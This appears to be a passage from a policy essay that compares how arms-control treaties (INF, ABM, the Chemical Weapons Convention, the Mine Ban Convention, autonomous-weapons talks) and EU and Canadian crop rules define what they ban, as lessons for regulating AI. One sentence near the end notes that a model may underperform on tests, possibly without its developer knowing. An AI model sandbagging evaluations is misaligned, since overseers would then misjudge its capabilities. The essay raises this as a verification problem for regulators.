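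The nuclear test ban has held surprisingly well, even though the treaty is not in force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. From then until 2025, the only confirmed tests were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed. The Arms Control Association credits the treaty with establishing a global norm. Computer simulations and subcritical experiments probably helped too, because they let the leading powers maintain their weapons without exploding any. Developers would have less reason to comply with a training cap if it left them no comparable substitute.

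Germany and Sweden also wanted to ban preparations for a test. Other negotiators rejected this as unnecessary, too hard to define and too expensive to verify, and the United States wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. A state may therefore dig a shaft and lower a device into it without breaking the rule. Allowing preparations is tolerable when a single test does limited harm, but it is a poor model for preventing superintelligence. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training.

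### The numbers in nuclear agreements

Hernandez's account of nuclear treaties in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* is mostly wrong. Hernandez claims that the treaties succeeded by banning precise precursors, such as zero-yield tests, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems with payloads above 500 kilograms and ranges above 300 kilometres.

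The plutonium and uranium figures are what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls "significant quantities". Each is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors use the figures to plan how closely to watch a site, and no treaty makes it unlawful to have more. Japan lawfully keeps over eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home under inspection, which is more than a thousand significant quantities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibits states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, and does not specify a quantity of material.

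The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that seven governments adopted in 1987. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The guidelines are not a treaty, and they don't stop any country from building or owning such a missile.

Hernandez could have made the same point with better examples. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on the size of the seismic waves from its tests. But the rock under the Soviet test site carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of equal yield. In 1988 Congress's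 Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance. The two governments agreed on direct measurements at each other's test sites in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that year.

A precise numerical limit can make a breach easy to establish, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce the limit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political agreement rather than a treaty, capped the country's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride. Iran exceeded the cap on 1 July 2019. The IAEA confirmed it the same day, and Iran's foreign minister did not deny it. Nobody had to argue about what the rule meant, but the deal still broke down because the United States had already left and Iran was exceeding the cap deliberately.

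### Missiles classified by their tests

Hernandez's broader advice, to regulate measurable precursors, fits the missile treaties better. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union severely limited their defenses against each other's long-range missiles. Each feared that the other would be more willing to strike first if it had good defenses. But both sides had thousands of missiles for shooting down aircraft, and a good enough one might also stop a nuclear warhead.

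The treaty therefore covered interceptors built and deployed for an ABM role, "or of a type tested in an ABM mode". This definition is a hybrid, because testing one missile determines the legal status of every missile of that type. The treaty also forbade the parties to give other missiles or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles. An outsider could hardly judge that capability by looking at a missile on its launcher, but satellites and distant radars could observe a test.

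The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode" either. The United States announced its own understanding, under which an interceptor had been tested in that mode if, for example, it had flown against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw the Soviet Union using a radar associated with the SA-5 air-defense missile to track strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet government answered that it was using the radar for range safety and instrumentation, which the American understanding exempted. The tracking stopped soon after the United States complained, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a more detailed, confidential definition.

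A radar's purpose was harder to settle. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Its location and direction were plain to see, but the Soviet Union claimed until 1989 that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. That year the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government then dismantled the radar.

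By the 1990s both sides wanted defenses against shorter-range missiles. In 1997 they drafted a clearer rule that would have banned testing these defenses against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. The agreement never entered into force, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It listed the existing types by name, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. For new types, it measured range in two ways:

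- For a ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance over which anyone had tested it.
- For a cruise missile, range meant the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before the fuel ran out.

The ballistic rule depended on an event that other countries could usually observe, and the cruise rule depended on what the missile could do. Both rules had problems. In 2012 Russia flew a new ballistic missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 kilometres. That put it above the treaty's upper limit, so Russia could then lawfully test it at about 2,000 kilometres. Analysts suspected it had carried a light load on the long flight. The treaty didn't specify the load, so a single favorable test settled the missile's legal classification. A capability threshold for AI would have the same weakness if the statute let developers choose the test set-up.

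The cruise missile in dispute was the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of the banned range.

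The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés the 9M729 missile's launch container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The attachés could not confirm this from the container, because range depends on the engine, the fuel and the weight of the missile inside. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the American accusation was right, but the proof came six years after the treaty ended.

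Russia also complained that American missile-defense sites in Europe use a launcher based on the Mk 41, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so, and that nobody had ever tested it that way. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon launched a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on the ground. It said that the set-up differed from the one in Europe, which may well be true. There is a similar argument over whether an AI model "can" do something if it would need tools it doesn't have.

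### Poisons and their purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, because many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses and their properties are a weaker guide to use than a missile's range. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits, and this exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

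Because the treaty refers to types and quantities, inspectors don't have to establish anyone's intentions directly. A laboratory with ten milligrams of the nerve agent sarin may plausibly be calibrating detectors, but one with ten tonnes is not. States must also declare many activities involving chemicals on three published lists, and inspectors can visit the plants. The lists help with monitoring but don't limit the ban. Novichok, the family of nerve agents used in an attempted murder in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, was not on the lists at the time. States added it the following year, but the purpose test already covered it.

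Chlorine has never been on the convention's lists, because cities need it to clean their water. In 2023 the convention's inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Before the attack, proving that a cylinder of chlorine was a weapon would have required evidence of how someone planned to use it. Once the cylinders had been dropped, their purpose was clear, and investigators had to prove who was responsible.

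States also disagreed about which purposes the treaty allows. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater where gunmen held some 800 hostages, and the gas killed more than 120 of them. Russia could call this law enforcement. It took until 2021 for the treaty's members to vote, over Russian opposition, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

The purpose test can also apply too broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. The defendant's conduct fit the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court did not accept that Congress had meant the law to cover a local assault.

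The treaty defines chemical weapons in open-ended terms, but by July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. That figure excludes undeclared weapons, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete.

### Mines that a person sets off

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 is much closer to a pure status rule. Its members may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and must destroy those they have. The convention defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An inspector can often tell whether a mine is banned by examining its fuse, without asking who owns it or why.

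A Claymore mine, a small box that fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful under the convention if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but not if it has a tripwire. Here the definition depends on how someone has set up the weapon. Similarly, an AI system may cross a threshold only after its operator connects it to a particular tool.

The main dispute over the wording concerns mines meant for vehicles. The convention exempts those with a device that explodes if somebody tampers with them. Some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Many members, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), hold that such a mine is anti-personnel whatever its maker calls it. Others reply that its designers meant it for vehicles. An earlier treaty covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The drafters of the 1997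 convention dropped "primarily" to narrow the loophole, but kept "designed".

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The largest military powers never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the war in Ukraine. They decided that they needed mines and did not claim that theirs fell outside the treaty's definition, so no change to its wording could have kept them in.

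### Autonomous weapons at the end of 2026

The debate over weapons that choose their own targets involves nearly all of these problems. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a description of "lethal autonomous weapon systems". According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the description covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without intervention by a human operator.

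This description is broader than the one in earlier drafts, because the parts need only be "operating together" rather than "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without it, so the older wording would have left the station out. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, in a combination that changes from hour to hour. The description also depends on what the parts are "capable" of, so equipment might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute. Governments might then have to review its legality as they do for weapons. Sari doubts that anyone can always tell in advance what the "system" is.

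A broad description does less damage here than it would in S. 5493, because fitting it does not make a weapon unlawful. Several delegations insisted on this at the talks in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and left the bans to a separate part of the draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft from that December, contains these rules among others:

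| Draft rule | What a violation depends on |
|---|---|
| No use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use | The weapon |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and no keeping them except a minimum for training and countermeasures | The weapon |
| No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | The weapon and the circumstances |
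| No attacks on civilians | The target |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off in time | How the user operates it |

The first and fourth rules largely restate existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a more substantive ban, covering autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them. The second phrase comes from the Mine Ban Convention, while "or used" would stop a government from evading the ban by citing the designer's intent. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

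It also wanted to limit the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry troops in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. Negotiators removed this limit from earlier drafts. Austria complained of further deletions in the final week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for any new prohibition.

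The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Instead, the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the text still provided for members to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty and is scathing about the result, but even the UN's disarmament chief acknowledged that people might call it a glass half empty.

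By the end of 2026, the experts had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, despite a decade of argument over the word "lethal", but the parties had not agreed to ban any of them. The main obstacle was disagreement among the parties about whether they wanted binding rules at all, rather than about how to define the weapons.

### One plant under different laws

Crop regulation allows an almost perfect comparison of conduct and status rules, because breeders can produce the same DNA by different methods. A *process-based* law depends on how the breeder made the plant, and a *product-based* law depends on the plant's characteristics.

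Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations throughout the DNA, and kept the few plants that turned out well. With the newer technique of gene editing, they can change a chosen spot in the DNA. The European Union's 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempts plants made by "mutagenesis", the general word for causing mutations. When gene editing arrived, the industry hoped the exemption would cover it.

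In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs, and that the exemption from EU GMO rules covers only methods with conventional uses and a long safety record. This included radiation but not gene editing. An edited plant therefore needed a full risk assessment and authorisation, while a plant with the same useful mutation produced by radiation needed neither, though it probably carried many other unintended mutations.

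The court had reasonable grounds for its decision, since new methods could produce new varieties much faster and nobody had long experience of them. But it was hard to prove which method had produced a plant. A laboratory can find one changed letter in a plant's DNA, but it can't tell from that letter whether an editing tool, a chemical or chance made the change. In 2020 Greenpeace and others published a test for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from the American company Cibus, which had promoted the crop as gene-edited. Cibus maintained that the mutation had arisen spontaneously in tissue culture. The test could detect the mutation but not show how it arose, so regulators depended on the breeder's own records.

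The EU has since changed its approach. Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved a new regulation on 17 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 16 July. Most of it will not apply for two years, so edited plants are still legally GMOs for now. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding are NGT-1, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes are NGT-2 and stay under the GMO rules. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide cannot be NGT-1.

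The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) applies, as its title says, to plants "obtained by certain new genomic techniques", so the method still decides whether a plant enters the scheme. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, is therefore only partly right to describe the reform as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how they were made. According to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* (2026), an NGT-1 plant needs verification, a seed label and an entry in a public database. A conventionally bred plant with identical DNA does not need the verification or the NGT label. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

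Canada regulates new crop plants by their traits, regardless of how they were made. Its seed regulations require a safety review before anyone releases a plant with a "novel trait", one that is new to that crop in Canada and could affect the environment. In 1995, for example, officials reviewed a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that Pioneer Hi-Bred had made with chemical mutagenesis and that the EU would have exempted.

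The table compares how the three sets of rules would treat two hypothetical traits, each the result of one small change to the plant's own DNA.

| Trait and method | EU after the 2018 ruling | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide tolerance, by chemicals | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt | Review if the trait is novel |
| Herbicide tolerance, by gene editing | GMO | NGT-2, under GMO rules | Review if the trait is novel |
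| Drought tolerance, by chemicals | Exempt | Exempt | Review if the trait is novel |
| Drought tolerance, by gene editing | GMO | NGT-1 after verification | Review if the trait is novel |

Canada's rule treats identical plants alike, but makes it harder for breeders to know in advance whether they need approval. A breeder knows from the start whether it is using gene editing, but may have to ask officials whether a trait is novel, because that depends on what Canadian farmers already grow and how the plant might behave in the wild. Novelty is also only a proxy for danger, and conventional breeders complain that the rule makes them seek approval for harmless plants.

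The EU's new scheme for plants resembles its approach to general-purpose AI. In both, the way a product is made brings it within the law, and evidence about the product itself can then lighten the duties. This works better for plants, because a breeder can show officials every change in the DNA.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

A regulator can read every number in a file of weights, just as a laboratory can read a plant's DNA, but can't tell from those numbers what the model can do. Weapons inspectors had an easier task because engineers can estimate a missile's maximum range from its size, fuel and engine, while nobody can calculate a comparable limit for a model.

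Physics determines how far a missile can fly, but the dispute over the range of Russia's 9M729 still lasted five years, partly because Russia could choose to fly it short distances. AI developers can also make a model underperform in a test, and unlike a missile, a model may underperform without its developer's knowledge.

The larger difference is that AI models can be copied. American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, watched crews crush or burn them, and compared the totals with the declared numbers. A hidden SS-20 needed a vehicle, a crew and a building, whereas a model can be hidden on a disk. One surviving copy can replace all the others within hours. Inspectors who counted declared copies would therefore learn very little about how many remained.

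Of these examples, seeds are the most like software because they copy themselves. In the late 1990s, farmers in southern Brazil began planting genetically modified soybeans smuggled from Argentina, although Brazilian courts had blocked their sale. The crop spread so widely that in 2003 the government allowed farmers to sell that year's harvest, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that made permanent legalisation possible. Published model weights spread much faster than the soybeans, which took a growing season to multiply, and they spread out of sight rather than in open fields.

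The chemical treaty's test of "types and quantities" also works poorly for AI models. Ten tonnes of sarin are evidence of a military purpose because no laboratory needs that much, but a company needs only one copy of a model, whether it wants to defend networks or attack them. The test would suit chips much better. If a hospital said it needed 20,000 H100s to read X-rays, an inspector could reasonably disbelieve it without examining any models.

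Finally, most of the weapons treaties restrained governments, which buy missiles and mines in known numbers and can retaliate if a rival cheats. The leading AI models belong to companies, and an attacker might break into computers with the same product that other customers use for office work. The chemical treaty is the closest precedent, since its inspectors visit private plants that make ordinary goods. But a company could send a copy of its model abroad over the internet before inspectors arrived, which a chemical plant can't do with its stock.
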